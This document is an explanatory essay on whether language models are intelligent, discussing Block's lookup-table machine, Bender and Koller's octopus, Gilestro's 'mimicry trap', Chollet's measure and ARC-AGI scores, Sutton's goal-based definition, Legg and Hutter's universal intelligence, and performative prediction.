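Suppose the interrogator asks the same question about Euclid's proof that Ben's teacher asked him. The machine finds a conversation that opens with this question and types the next line, which is Ben's answer. If the interrogator asks for the reason, the machine finds and types the matching line. A member of the team did the multiplication and division, and the machine only matched strings of letters.

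Block says that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers. A two-way radio also produces sensible replies that come from somebody else, but that person hears the questions. The machine's programmers never hear the interrogator, so the machine itself has the capacity to reply. Block concludes that the definition of intelligence is wrong, because the machine meets it without being intelligent. He holds that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it, a doctrine he calls psychologism.

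According to Block, a machine designed by people can still have intelligence of its own if its programmers gave it ways of learning and solving problems, just as our intelligence is ours even though we owe much of it to our parents. The list machine is different because, if it makes a clever pun, a particular programmer thought of that pun for that conversation.

Others accuse Block of giving the word "intelligent" a new meaning. He answers with the story of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and does well against both. Jones moves second on one board and first on the other, and he copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other's board, a trick he read about in a comic book. When we find this out, we stop thinking that he is a genius, but we haven't changed what we mean by "intelligent". We always knew that a performance could mislead us by reproducing the results of someone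 else's intelligence.

Under psychologism, a thinker need not work the way people do. Block imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose minds work quite differently from ours. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. His argument excludes only one way of producing replies, which is to look them up in a list. He admits he can't say much about what such a machine lacks beyond a certain "richness" of processing. The list machine is therefore a clear case at one extreme, but it gives us no method for judging a system that is neither a list nor a person.

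### Whether such a machine could exist

Nobody could build Block's machine, because its list of sensible conversations would be too long to store. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000^1,000 = 10^4000 possible strings of 1,000 words. Most are gibberish, so the list of sensible conversations would be far shorter. Block's own rough estimate assumes 100 sentences with 10^15 meaningful choices for each, which gives 10^1500 conversations. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Even if each atom could store a whole conversation, together they would hold only one part in 10^1420 of the list. Block mentions that a simplified English of 850 words would help, but it would still allow about 10^2929 strings of 1,000 words.

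Block replies that his argument only needs the machine to be logically possible, because the view he attacks is about what intelligence is. Suppose someone defined a forgery as a copy that experts can tell from the original. We could refute this definition by describing a perfect forgery, even if nobody will ever be skilled enough to paint one.

Defenders of the behavioural view could amend it by defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly without an explosion of search, in which the work multiplies with every step added to the problem. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that preventing such an explosion is the task of intelligence. Block replies that the amendment puts a condition on what happens inside the machine, so anyone who adopts it has accepted his conclusion. He adds that the condition is hard to set at the right level. If a system must avoid the explosion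 altogether, people may not qualify as intelligent, because our own methods may only postpone it. If postponing it is enough, a version of the machine with fewer stored conversations and some of Weizenbaum's tricks might qualify.

In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro uses the size of the machine to argue that any system that somebody could actually build and that passed a rigorous enough test would have to be doing something more interesting than looking up replies. He makes a similar point about language models, using Meta's Llama 3.1 70B as an example. Its roughly 70 billion parameters take up about 140 gigabytes, while Gilestro puts its training text at 4 to 15 terabytes, some 30 to 100 times as much. The model can't contain all of this text, yet it reproduces patterns from the text in situations that are new to it.

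This is a good reason to believe that no language model is Block's machine, but it shows much less about what the models do instead. Gilestro himself points out that gzip, a program that shrinks files, also exploits patterns in text without understanding any of it. He adds that models do memorise particular passages and test questions, so a given answer may still have come from memory. There are also many shortcuts between a complete list and real understanding. For example, Ana could memorise a single template for Euclid's proof and fill in whatever primes the teacher names, without knowing why the proof works.

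The reply doesn't refute Block either. If we give a machine more credit for its answers because it is too small to be looking them up, we already accept that it matters how the machine produces them. Block is right about the definition. Gilestro's point also holds, since a long and searching conversation is much better evidence of intelligence in the real world than it would be if storage were unlimited.

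### Form without meaning

The linguist Emily Bender and her colleague Alexander Koller make another argument, about what language models learn from, in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define "form" as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page or the bytes in a file, and "meaning" as the relation between these forms and something outside language, in particular what speakers intend to communicate.

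1. A language model that learns only from text receives only form.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from just one of the things it connects.
4. So the model does not learn meaning.

They illustrate this with an octopus. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows nothing about life on land, but it becomes good at predicting what each of them will say next. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them, and it manages small talk well. Then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to fight it off with some sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, so it can't give useful advice.

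In 2021, Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors gave the argument its slogan in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. "Stochastic" means involving chance. They wrote that a language model stitches together pieces of text according to how likely they are to occur together, "without any reference to meaning", and that readers supply the meaning themselves. They also warned about the environmental cost of training and the biases in text from the internet. Gilestro thinks that these concerns are legitimate and that the slogan reasonably described earlier models such as GPT-2, but he objects to people applying it unchanged to later models.

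The argument is weaker than it was in 2021, partly because many models now also learn from images or from the results of running code. The claim that form alone can't reveal meaning is also open to doubt. The people who wrote the text had seen bears, and their writing reflects what bears are like. A reader who had never heard of bears could work out from enough hunting stories that they are large, that they climb trees and that people fear them. Researchers have also recovered board positions and map coordinates from inside models that learned only from text.

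The octopus story suggests that a system trained on form will fail when something new happens, but current assistants give usable advice about bears and sticks. Bender could reply that the models were trained on an internet full of advice about bears, which the octopus never saw. That is fair, but then the octopus may have failed because it had too little text, not because it lacked meaning. She could also say that the advice means nothing to the model, however good it is. But then the story doesn't support her view, because she would conclude the same thing if the octopus had saved the islander's life.

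Gilestro finds the same difficulty in the work of the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who calls AI "agency without intelligence". As Gilestro reconstructs the argument, intelligence requires processing meanings, language models process only the formal structure of text, and so they have no intelligence. The conclusion follows from the premises, but if a sceptic attributes every correct answer to formal structure, no one could discover that a model was processing meanings. Gilestro says he would withdraw his criticism if Floridi or a defender named an observation that would count against the claim about formal structure.

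### When "mere mimicry" is a testable charge

Gilestro calls this pattern the mimicry trap. People start with a commitment to the view that some kind of creature or machine can't have a certain ability. When it behaves in a way they would accept as evidence of the ability in anyone else, they redescribe the behaviour as imitation and keep their view.

Gilestro's historical example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved woman in Boston who published a book of accomplished poems in 1773. Many white readers did not believe an African could have written them, so the book opened with a statement by eighteen prominent Bostonians that she had. Thomas Jefferson later wrote that religion had produced a Phillis Wheatley but could not produce a poet. Gilestro thinks no poem she could have written would have changed Jefferson's mind. He stresses that he is comparing only the form of the reasoning, and that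 nothing in the debate about language models is comparable to the wrongs done to enslaved people.

But the charge of mimicry is sometimes true, and people have often tested it. In the early 1900s, a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when Hans couldn't see the questioner. The horse was responding to tiny movements people made without noticing. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell uses a calculating horse as a warning about AI. She argues that we lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition and should borrow some from people who study babies and animals.

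A test can also provide evidence against mimicry. Gilestro describes an experiment in which bumblebees watched a demonstrator roll a distant ball to a target for a sugar reward. When the observers had their turn alone, they rolled the nearest ball, whereas bees that only copied the demonstrator would have chosen the distant one.

Gilestro asks sceptics to say what would convince them, and he sets three conditions for their answer. They must describe a test that somebody could run, with a measurable result, so "real understanding" doesn't qualify. The same result must count as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal. They must also choose the test before they see the results, and change their minds if the system passes. Pfungst's tests meet these conditions, and so does the teacher's question to Ben.

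Researchers can check the complaint that a model had already seen the answers by using problems written after its training ended, or by searching the training text for overlaps. Gilestro regards such checks as routine and necessary. He objects when people make this complaint about every result without checking, since humans also learn by studying problems like the ones they later solve.

One of Gilestro's own examples needs such a check. In a 2025 study by Loru and colleagues, six language models judged the credibility of news sources and agreed with expert ratings 85 to 97% of the time. Untrained people did no better than chance, but Loru and colleagues called the models' success an illusion of knowledge. Gilestro sees a double standard here, and he has a point. Still, the models may have been trained on discussions of those sources, or even on the ratings. Anyone who wants to credit them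 with judgement should first test them on sources that appeared after their training.

He also puts his case in terms of probability. Let I be the claim that a system is intelligent, B its behaviour, and M the evidence about how it works inside. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, gives

P(I | B, M) ∝ P(B, M | I) × P(I).

The probability that a system is intelligent, given the evidence, is proportional to how probable this seemed beforehand, multiplied by how likely the evidence would be if the system were intelligent. Suppose we start with a 10% chance that a system is intelligent, or odds of 1 to 9. If we then see evidence that is 20 times as likely from an intelligent system as from an unintelligent one, the odds become 20 to 9, or a probability of about 69%.

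A sceptic might say that intelligence also requires a hidden essence, E, which makes no difference to a system's behaviour or to anything we could find inside it. Any evidence would then be equally likely with or without E, so someone who starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the system has E will still think so after any number of tests. Gilestro invokes Ockham's razor, the principle that we should not assume more things than we need. Scientists accept electrons, which they can't see, because electrons have effects that help explain what they can see, whereas E explains nothing and only protects the sceptic's verdict from the evidence.

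Gilestro's argument works against a sceptic who believes in such an essence, but fewer people do than its readers might assume, and Block does not. His machine lacks something that makes no difference to its conversation, but anyone who opened it up would find the list. His claim therefore has consequences for M, and an engineer could check it.

A critic may also think that a system's history affects whether it counts as intelligent. A perfect counterfeit differs from a genuine banknote only in who printed it. That is a real difference, though it can't be found by examining the notes and might be found only in the printer's records. Strength is different, because someone who can lift 100 kilograms is strong however she got her muscles. Much of the dispute is about whether intelligence is more like being genuine or more like being strong. Gilestro tests our intuitions by supposing that a current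 language model had arrived in an alien probe, with the same behaviour and inner workings, and that nobody knew how it had been made. He expects that many people would think it more likely to be intelligent than they do now. He accepts that a system's history is evidence about what it can do, and asks only how much weight it should keep once there is plenty of direct evidence.

His case also depends on his definition of intelligence as flexible success at achieving goals in many environments, especially new ones. People who think intelligence requires a body, or a place in a community of speakers, avoid the trap if they say so openly. Their claim is about a different property, which the tests he describes don't measure.

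### Chollet's measure

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* makes the source of a performance matter in a way that we can partly test from outside. Chollet argues that skill at any particular task can be bought. Developers can build knowledge of the task into a system or give it enormous amounts of practice, and its score will rise in either case. The score alone therefore doesn't tell us how efficiently the system learns new skills, which is what he means by intelligence. A simplified version of his formula is

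intelligence ≈ average over tasks of (S × D) / (P + E).

S is the skill the learner reaches. D is the difficulty of generalising, which is 0 if practice covered everything in the test and approaches 1 as the test differs more from practice. P is the relevant knowledge the learner started with, and E is the relevant information it gained from experience (not Gilestro's essence, as before). Chollet defines these quantities by the length of the shortest computer program that would do a given job. No general method can calculate that length, so real tests can only approximate his measure.

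Suppose Dina and Emil both score 90% on a test of a card game that was new to them. Both started with 2 units of knowledge, and the test was equally far from what each had practised, so D is 0.5 for both. Dina played 10 hands beforehand, which count as 1 unit of experience, and Emil played 280, which count as 28. Dina's result is 0.9 × 0.5 / (2 + 1) = 0.15, and Emil's is 0.9 × 0.5 / (2 + 28) = 0.015. By this measure, she is ten times as intelligent as him on this task. If Emil had already played every hand in his test, D would be 0, and his result would also be 0 despite his 90% score.

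Block asks what processing produces each reply, while Chollet asks how the learner acquired the skill. Two learners with very different internal processing could therefore get the same result under Chollet's approach. Block's machine would still get no credit for learning, because its programmers had put in every reply before the conversation began.

By Chollet's measure, a surgeon who needed thirty years to become excellent may be less intelligent than a student who picked up a card game in an afternoon. Chollet accepts this distinction between skill and intelligence, and regards the surgeon's excellence as skill. People who use "intelligent" to praise what someone can do will find this hard to accept.

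### The ARC tests

Chollet designed a test to go with the theory, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. The test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles rely on ideas that most people have from childhood, such as objects, counting and symmetry, to keep prior knowledge roughly equal. The organisers keep the final puzzles secret to limit practice. The ARC Prize Foundation now runs the tests. On the second version, ARC-AGI-2, leading models scored about 3% in May 2025, and by July 2026 a model had reached 92.5%.

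ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the first two versions of ARC-AGI as measuring "passive fluid intelligence". ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is interactive. A system must explore unfamiliar games, infer their rules and goals, and plan its moves without instructions (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). The best AI score at its release was 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

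Some of the difficulty came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the games and controls what it can remember. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) said the company was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the test although it had beaten a full-length Pokémon game. One of the two settings lets the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other condenses long conversations so that they fit in its context window. With both settings on, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level.

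ARC Prize tested the next model, GPT-6 Astra, in September with two harnesses. According to its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model selects. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The higher-scoring run also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

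Scores from different harnesses are not comparable. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. It also says that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

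The Standard figure is the right one for comparing models from different companies. It is less clear which figure is better for comparing a model with a person, since people don't lose their train of thought between moves in a game. ARC Prize says the adapter's features help with memory and contain no hints about the games.

The number of moves is closer to what Chollet wanted to measure, because each move gives the player more experience. Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. In OpenAI's announcement of the model, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize described this as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". Scores have since risen. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the technology site Paktechstan, reported in December that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a provider adapter. In ARC Prize's competitions, where the winning programs can run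 offline, the best entries scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 and 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that models can only repeat stored answers, because the games in the final test are secret. But ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra has artificial general intelligence (AGI). Chollet had explained why in 2024, when OpenAI's o3 did well on the first version of the test. He wrote that passing did not amount to AGI because o3 still failed at some very easy tasks, and that we would know AGI had arrived when it became impossible to invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. The tests also cover a narrow range, since a system can be good at short puzzle games and bad at many other things.

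Prior knowledge is a further problem. Keeping the games secret stops developers from training a model on the answers, but not from training it on thousands of similar games. A model might do well because it learns efficiently, or because it has already practised learning this kind of game many times. By Chollet's measure these are very different achievements, and we can't tell from the score alone which one the model has managed.

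## The view that intelligence means achieving goals in the world

Every ARC game has a winning position, which gives a system playing it a goal. Richard Sutton thinks that a system trained only to predict human text has no goal and therefore isn't intelligent. Sutton invented several of the main techniques of reinforcement learning and received the 2024 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. He made his case in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, titled *Richard Sutton*.

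### Sutton's case

Sutton borrows his definition from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) defines intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The words "computational part" exclude resources such as muscles and money. A chess player who breaks both arms is as intelligent as before, even if she can no longer move her pieces. Sutton, who had already written about the definition in *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence* (2020), emphasizes the word "goals". He says that a system without goals is merely behaving.

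Patel replied that a language model does have a goal, to predict the next token. Sutton answered that this is not a goal because it "doesn't change the world". The model's predictions have no influence on the tokens it receives.

Sutton also objects that the models don't learn to predict what will happen, which he thinks a world model has to do. Their training text records what people said or did in various situations, and they learn to continue it as those people would. Suppose everyone in a village believes the lake ice is safe until the end of March, and a model learns from their letters. It will correctly predict that a villager writing on 20 March will call the ice safe. That prediction can be right even if the ice is unsafe, which a person would find out by walking on it.

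Sutton's alternative is an agent that receives sensations, acts and gets rewards throughout its life. It is intelligent to the extent that it changes its actions to get more reward. Its knowledge is about this stream of events, for example that one event tends to follow another, so it can check what it knows against what happens next. The reward can be anything; Sutton's examples are winning at chess and, for a squirrel, getting nuts. He would also add some reward for understanding the environment better.

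A reward may come long after the actions that led to it. Temporal difference learning, one of Sutton's techniques, deals with this delay by having the agent keep an estimate of how well things are going. Suppose a chess player's estimated chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.7 when she captures a bishop. That rise reinforces the capture long before the game ends. The agent also learns the consequences of its actions, using everything it observes because the rewards alone would provide too little information.

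Such an agent never stops learning. Sutton thinks this is necessary because the world is too big for anyone to teach in advance. For example, a new employee has to find out what her own clients like, because no training text could have included that.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

McCarthy thought there was not yet a solid definition of intelligence that did without a comparison to people, since nobody could say in general which kinds of computation deserved the name. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, offer a definition that avoids this difficulty by ignoring what kind of computation an agent performs. They measure how well it achieves goals across all the environments that a computer could simulate, subject to a limit on the total reward:

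Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

The agent, π, is modeled as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action based on everything that has happened so far. The environment, μ, is a similar rule for what the agent observes next and how much reward it gets. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is limited to at most 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Because each extra bit halves 2^(−K(μ)), simple environments count for much more than complicated ones. The sum, Σ, runs over all the environments, and the result, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

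For example, suppose there are only two environments. In one, the agent earns reward by alternating between two buttons, and the shortest program for this environment is 3 bits long. The other is a board game whose shortest program is 5 bits long. Real programs would be far longer, but these lengths give convenient weights of 2^(−3) = 1/8 and 2^(−5) = 1/32.

| Agent | Expected reward, buttons | Expected reward, board game | Υ |
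|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1/8 + 0.9/32 ≈ 0.041 |
| All-rounder | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8/8 + 0.3/32 ≈ 0.109 |

The all-rounder scores more than two and a half times as much. Legg and Hutter likewise say that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess superbly and could do nothing else, has very low universal intelligence.

Most of the gap in the table comes from the weights, since the unweighted averages are 0.5 and 0.55. Legg and Hutter defend the weights with Ockham's razor. An intelligent person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, although a complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. They argue that an agent should bet on simple explanations, so the measure should reward it for that. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects this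 appeal to Ockham's razor. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that real tests can only approximate Υ, which is also true of Chollet's measure.

The formula contains no term for how the agent came to behave as it does, which matters for the dispute about imitation. A language model gives the probability of each next token, given the text so far, which is the form that Legg and Hutter require of π. If it collects a lot of reward in many environments, it scores well, however it was trained. Even Block's list machine would get credit for every environment that its list covered. Someone who wants to use this measure against imitators must therefore show that imitators would earn little reward. Sutton says that current methods generalise poorly from one situation to another, which would lower their scores, but that is a claim about performance that researchers can test.

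McCarthy was also more willing than Sutton is to call imitators intelligent. He wrote that a machine that could pass as human to a knowledgeable observer should certainly count as intelligent, and that a machine might be intelligent without being able to do this. He thought intelligence came in kinds and degrees, and called some programs "somewhat intelligent".

### Whether prediction is a goal

Sutton's argument from goals can be set out in steps.

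1. A system is intelligent only if it has goals and some ability to achieve them.
2. To have a goal is to aim at some change in the world.
3. A language model cannot influence the tokens that it predicts.
4. So predicting them is not a goal.
5. The model has no other goal.
6. So the model is not intelligent.

Step 3 is true of pretraining, where the text is already written. Step 2 is harder to accept. Legg and Hutter illustrate their framework with a game in which someone tosses two coins and the player guesses how many heads will come up, winning both coins if she is right. With fair coins, she should always guess one head, which comes up half the time. If each coin lands heads 80% of the time, two heads come up 64% of the time, and an intelligent player will notice and change her guess. She can get better at achieving her goal even though her guesses don't affect how the coins land.

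Sutton could answer that she wants the money, and that winning it changes the world. But an astronomer may want to know when a comet will return only out of curiosity, and she cannot move the comet. Sutton seems to accept goals like hers, since he allows a reward for understanding one's environment. A better objection is that the astronomer chooses where to aim her telescope, whereas a model in pretraining doesn't choose what it reads next.

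In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (October 2025), Patel argues that imitation and reinforcement learning are less different than Sutton thinks. Reinforcement learning proceeds in episodes, such as whole games of chess. Patel describes pretraining as reinforcement learning in which each episode is one token long. The model predicts the next token, and its reward depends on how good the prediction was.

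The mathematics partly supports him. If the reward is the pretraining penalty with its sign reversed, raising the reward is the same as lowering the penalty. But a cruder reward would produce a different model. Suppose again that 70 of every 100 writers finish a sentence with the truth and 30 with a popular mistake. The model draws one answer and gets 1 point if it matches the writer's. If it gives the truth 70% of the time and the mistake 30% of the time, it averages 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points. If it always gives the truth, it averages 0.7, so this reward would train it to stop reproducing the mistake.

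However, such a short episode leaves out what Sutton values in reinforcement learning, which is that the learner's actions affect the situations it faces later. A chess player has to find her next move in a position that her last move helped create. In pretraining, the model's guesses don't affect the text it sees next. If its best guess for the capital of Italy is "Paris", the text still continues with "Rome", and the model makes its next prediction from there.

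Step 5 was already out of date for the leading models when Sutton gave the interview. Patel pointed out that a model trained with reinforcement learning had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and seemed to have the goal of getting the problems right. Sutton accepted that such systems can have the goal of finding a proof. He said mathematics was different because it consists of working out the consequences of assumptions, whereas the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned.

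Programming falls between the two. A programmer can work out much of what a program will do by reasoning, but she also runs it to see whether it crashes. When a model receives the results of running its code and training rewards it for code that works, it is learning from what happened, which may differ from what any person would have said. Patel concedes that people build the environments for this training and choose the skills it teaches. That is a fair complaint about how narrow the experience is, but Sutton can't use it to deny that the model has a goal, because he says the reward can be anything.

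### Human text as a starting point

Patel repeatedly asked whether a model of human writing could be a good prior, meaning a set of initial expectations from which to learn by experience. If a problem has a single correct answer, 20 tokens long, a system that chooses tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 will find it about once in 10^94 attempts, so a verifier will have no correct answers to reward. A pretrained model that gets the answer right once in 50 attempts has about an 87% chance of at least one success in 100, and training can reinforce that success.

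Sutton rejects the idea that language models have prior knowledge. He says a prior is an initial belief about the truth, so it requires a standard of truth, which language models lack. In reinforcement learning, the right thing to do is whatever brings reward. But when a language model contributes to a conversation, he argues, nothing defines the right thing to say, and the model gets no feedback on whether it said it.

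Pretraining does have a standard, the token that actually came next, but Sutton is right that this is only a record of what somebody wrote. The model's expectations can still be useful once a better standard arrives. Suppose a girl copies the way her aunt casts a fishing line, without knowing what the line is for. When she learns that the aim is to catch fish, she can start checking her technique against the number she catches, and she will improve much sooner than someone who has never held a rod. What she learned by copying helps her, even if it doesn't count as "knowledge about catching fish". Patel compares this to a dairy heating milk, which is worth doing even though people will want to drink the milk cold.

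Sutton's more practical objection is that methods built on human knowledge have historically tended to lose to methods that learn from experience, a pattern he calls "the bitter lesson". He grants that starting with human knowledge need not be harmful in itself. Patel has the better argument on the narrower question of whether a prior can come before the standard that tests it.

### Predictions that change what they predict

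Sutton's remark that predicting tokens doesn't influence them describes pretraining, when a surprising token changes the model's parameters but the model has no effect on the text. When people use the finished model, its answers affect what they do, but their surprising replies normally don't change its parameters.

Sutton stresses the latter point. Patel objected that you can ask a model what a user is likely to say next, and that models solving a problem often notice an error and start again. Sutton replied that a model isn't meaningfully predicting anything if it doesn't change when something unexpected happens. A model does adjust within a single conversation, because the unexpected reply becomes part of the text it continues from. But the adjustment is normally lost when the conversation ends, and Patel agrees that the lack of lasting learning on the job is a serious gap. He adds that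 reinforcement learning from outcomes is a slow way to fill it, because a pass or fail carries at most one bit of information about an attempt that may run to tens of thousands of tokens.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In their example, a bank estimates that an applicant is likely to default on a loan, so it charges her a high interest rate, and the higher payments make her more likely to default.

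Ordinary supervised learning assumes a fixed distribution of cases, D, and looks for the parameters, θ, that give the smallest average error on it. Perdomo and colleagues replace D with D(θ), the distribution that results when people act on the predictions of a model with parameters θ, so changing θ changes both the predictions and the events being predicted. They call the model's average error on D(θ) its performative risk.

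They work through the case of a biased coin, and the same mathematics fits a restaurant guide. Suppose that well-known restaurants are full on 70% of Fridays, and that diners who see a high forecast take it as a recommendation. If the guide's forecast is 0.5 + θ, the chance that such a restaurant will be full is

0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1θ.

The publisher first uses old records to forecast 0.7, so θ is 0.2. The forecast attracts diners, which raises the chance to 0.72. She retrains the guide on the new records and forecasts 0.72, which raises the chance to 0.722. After a few more rounds, both numbers settle at about 0.7222. Perdomo and colleagues call this performative stability, which means the guide is as accurate as it can be about the Fridays its own forecast influences.

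If the guide's forecast is 0.75, the restaurants are full 72.5% of the time, so the forecast is a little too high. But its average squared error is 0.2000, slightly lower than the 0.2006 at the stable point, because outcomes become easier to predict as their probability moves away from one half. A publisher who tries many forecasts and keeps the one with the smallest error will end up at 0.75, which makes the restaurants easier to predict by filling them more often.

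So a predictor can influence events even if nothing in its training favours doing so, as when the publisher retrains it on the latest records. If the training instead accounts for how each forecast changes the outcome, predicting well becomes a goal in Sutton's sense, because the best way to achieve it may be to change the world. Perdomo and colleagues note that any performative prediction problem can be recast as reinforcement learning. Pretraining on a fixed text gives a model no incentive to influence events.

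The economist Oskar Morgenstern believed that economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority would disturb the economy it described. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a later review with the same main title, describes how three scholars replied by showing that some forecast will match the outcome it causes, as long as the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately and efficiently, however the predictions affect them, but that such predictions are often undesirable. For example, the bank could perfectly predict defaults that its own interest rates had caused.

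A language model's answers can be performative too. If someone asks whether her chest pain needs a doctor, the answer may determine whether she sees one. Some answers also end up on web pages that developers use to train later models, so over several generations even the pretraining data is partly a result of earlier predictions. Sutton is right about one model learning from one fixed text, but his point doesn't apply when people use the model.

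### Minds that cannot act

According to step 1 of the argument, intelligence depends on some ability to achieve goals. In *Mental Reality*, Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, beings who seem to have minds without any such ability. He described them as "sentient, intelligent creatures" (quoted in Atheist Ethicist's blog post *On Desire 2018. Part 19*, 2018). They are rooted to the ground and take a profound interest in the local weather. A Weather Watcher may long for rain all summer and be delighted when it comes, but it can do nothing to cause it.

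Strawson was attacking the most widely held theory of desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), this theory holds roughly that to want something is to be disposed to do whatever you believe will bring it about. Strawson holds instead that to want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case and displeasure when it seems not to be. The encyclopedia adds that his examples might include real people whose neurological injuries have removed their dispositions to act.

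It also describes a theory by Timothy Schroeder that is closer to Sutton's view. For Schroeder, a creature wants something if it uses representations of it to drive learning from reward. This theory also implies that a creature that could never move might have desires, as long as it could represent things and learn. A person could therefore agree with Sutton that reward is important and still deny that wanting something requires the power to change it.

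One reply is that the Weather Watchers would act if they could. Milligan, in *Whimsical Desires*, warns that this makes the theory of desire too easy to defend, because we can say that anyone who wants something would bring it about if he could. McCarthy's definition still needs something like this reply. A completely paralysed person has not lost her intelligence, and the natural explanation is that she keeps the computational part of an ability but has lost the other parts. If a device turned her brain signals into speech, she could pursue her goals again.

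If we say this about her, we also have to ask whether a language model without tools would achieve goals if somebody connected it to them. That depends on what it would do with the tools, so its having no effects now doesn't settle whether it is intelligent.

The Weather Watchers example also separates two requirements that Sutton tends to combine, having a tested model of the world and changing the world. He says that making a prediction and then seeing what happens gives you a standard of truth. A Weather Watcher that predicts rain gets this feedback, so it can have a tested model of the weather, in Sutton's sense, without changing anything.

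Legg and Hutter allow that an agent without an objective might be intelligent in an abstract sense. They exclude this kind of intelligence because it would be unobservable and have no practical consequences. That is a sensible reason for an engineer to leave it out of a measurement, but it doesn't show that the Weather Watchers lack intelligence. Strawson, however, only stipulates that they are intelligent, and someone who strictly accepts McCarthy's definition can reject this. The paralysed person is the stronger example because we already know that she is intelligent.

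None of this makes a pretrained model a Weather Watcher. In *Mental Reality*, Strawson counts only beings with experiences as having minds, so he would not count a machine without experience, however well it predicted the weather. He says openly that this view is an intuition and that he has no argument for it.

### Tools, agents and discoveries

Changing the world is not enough to make something intelligent. Printing presses altered religion, science and politics, but nobody thinks a press is intelligent. Strawson describes an even simpler machine that sorts pieces correctly by shape without any awareness of doing so. It is a surface with a round hole and a square hole, which let circular pieces fall into one box and square pieces into another.

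Achieving a goal can be a poor sign of intelligence. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and points to each in turn, asking, "Yes or no?" Anyone who says yes gets the note. After twelve rounds, a sensible player says yes every time, but the man has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says yes in the thirteenth. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence means choosing the action most likely to succeed given what one knows, which is why they average performance over many environments.

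People who say that a language model changes the world can mean very different things. If a town's water pump keeps failing, an engineer might ask a model to explain the manual and then repair the pump herself. Here the model is a tool, and a clearly printed manual might have helped her as much.

The town might instead connect the model to the valves and instruct it to keep the reservoir above three metres. If a valve jams and the model opens another, reads the new water level and adjusts again, it is acting as an agent with an assigned goal. One can test this by changing the target or blocking the usual route and checking whether the model changes its actions to meet the goal, which a printing press cannot do.

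Or the model might work out from old records that the pump fails whenever a factory upstream rinses its tanks, which nobody had realised. It would then have produced new knowledge, and the town would benefit even if the model controlled nothing. An agent, by contrast, can keep a reservoir full for years using only methods that every water engineer knows. Sutton's definition concerns agents, so pointing out that a model is widely useful as a tool does little to answer him.

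Evidence of models acting as agents counters part of his case. For example, the small language model in *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* moved a robot. Patel points to models that can write whole working applications, which then do things on other people's computers. The claim that "it cannot change the world" is false if it refers to systems like these.

It is unclear whether imitation alone could have produced these results. The robot's model had gone through reinforcement learning on its tasks, and Patel himself says that models needed both human text and rewards to reach such results. The fairest test would be to give a model that has only been pretrained the same tools and tasks, and compare its success with the fully trained version's. Any success would count against Sutton, while a large gap would suggest that much of the fully trained version's success came from the rewards.

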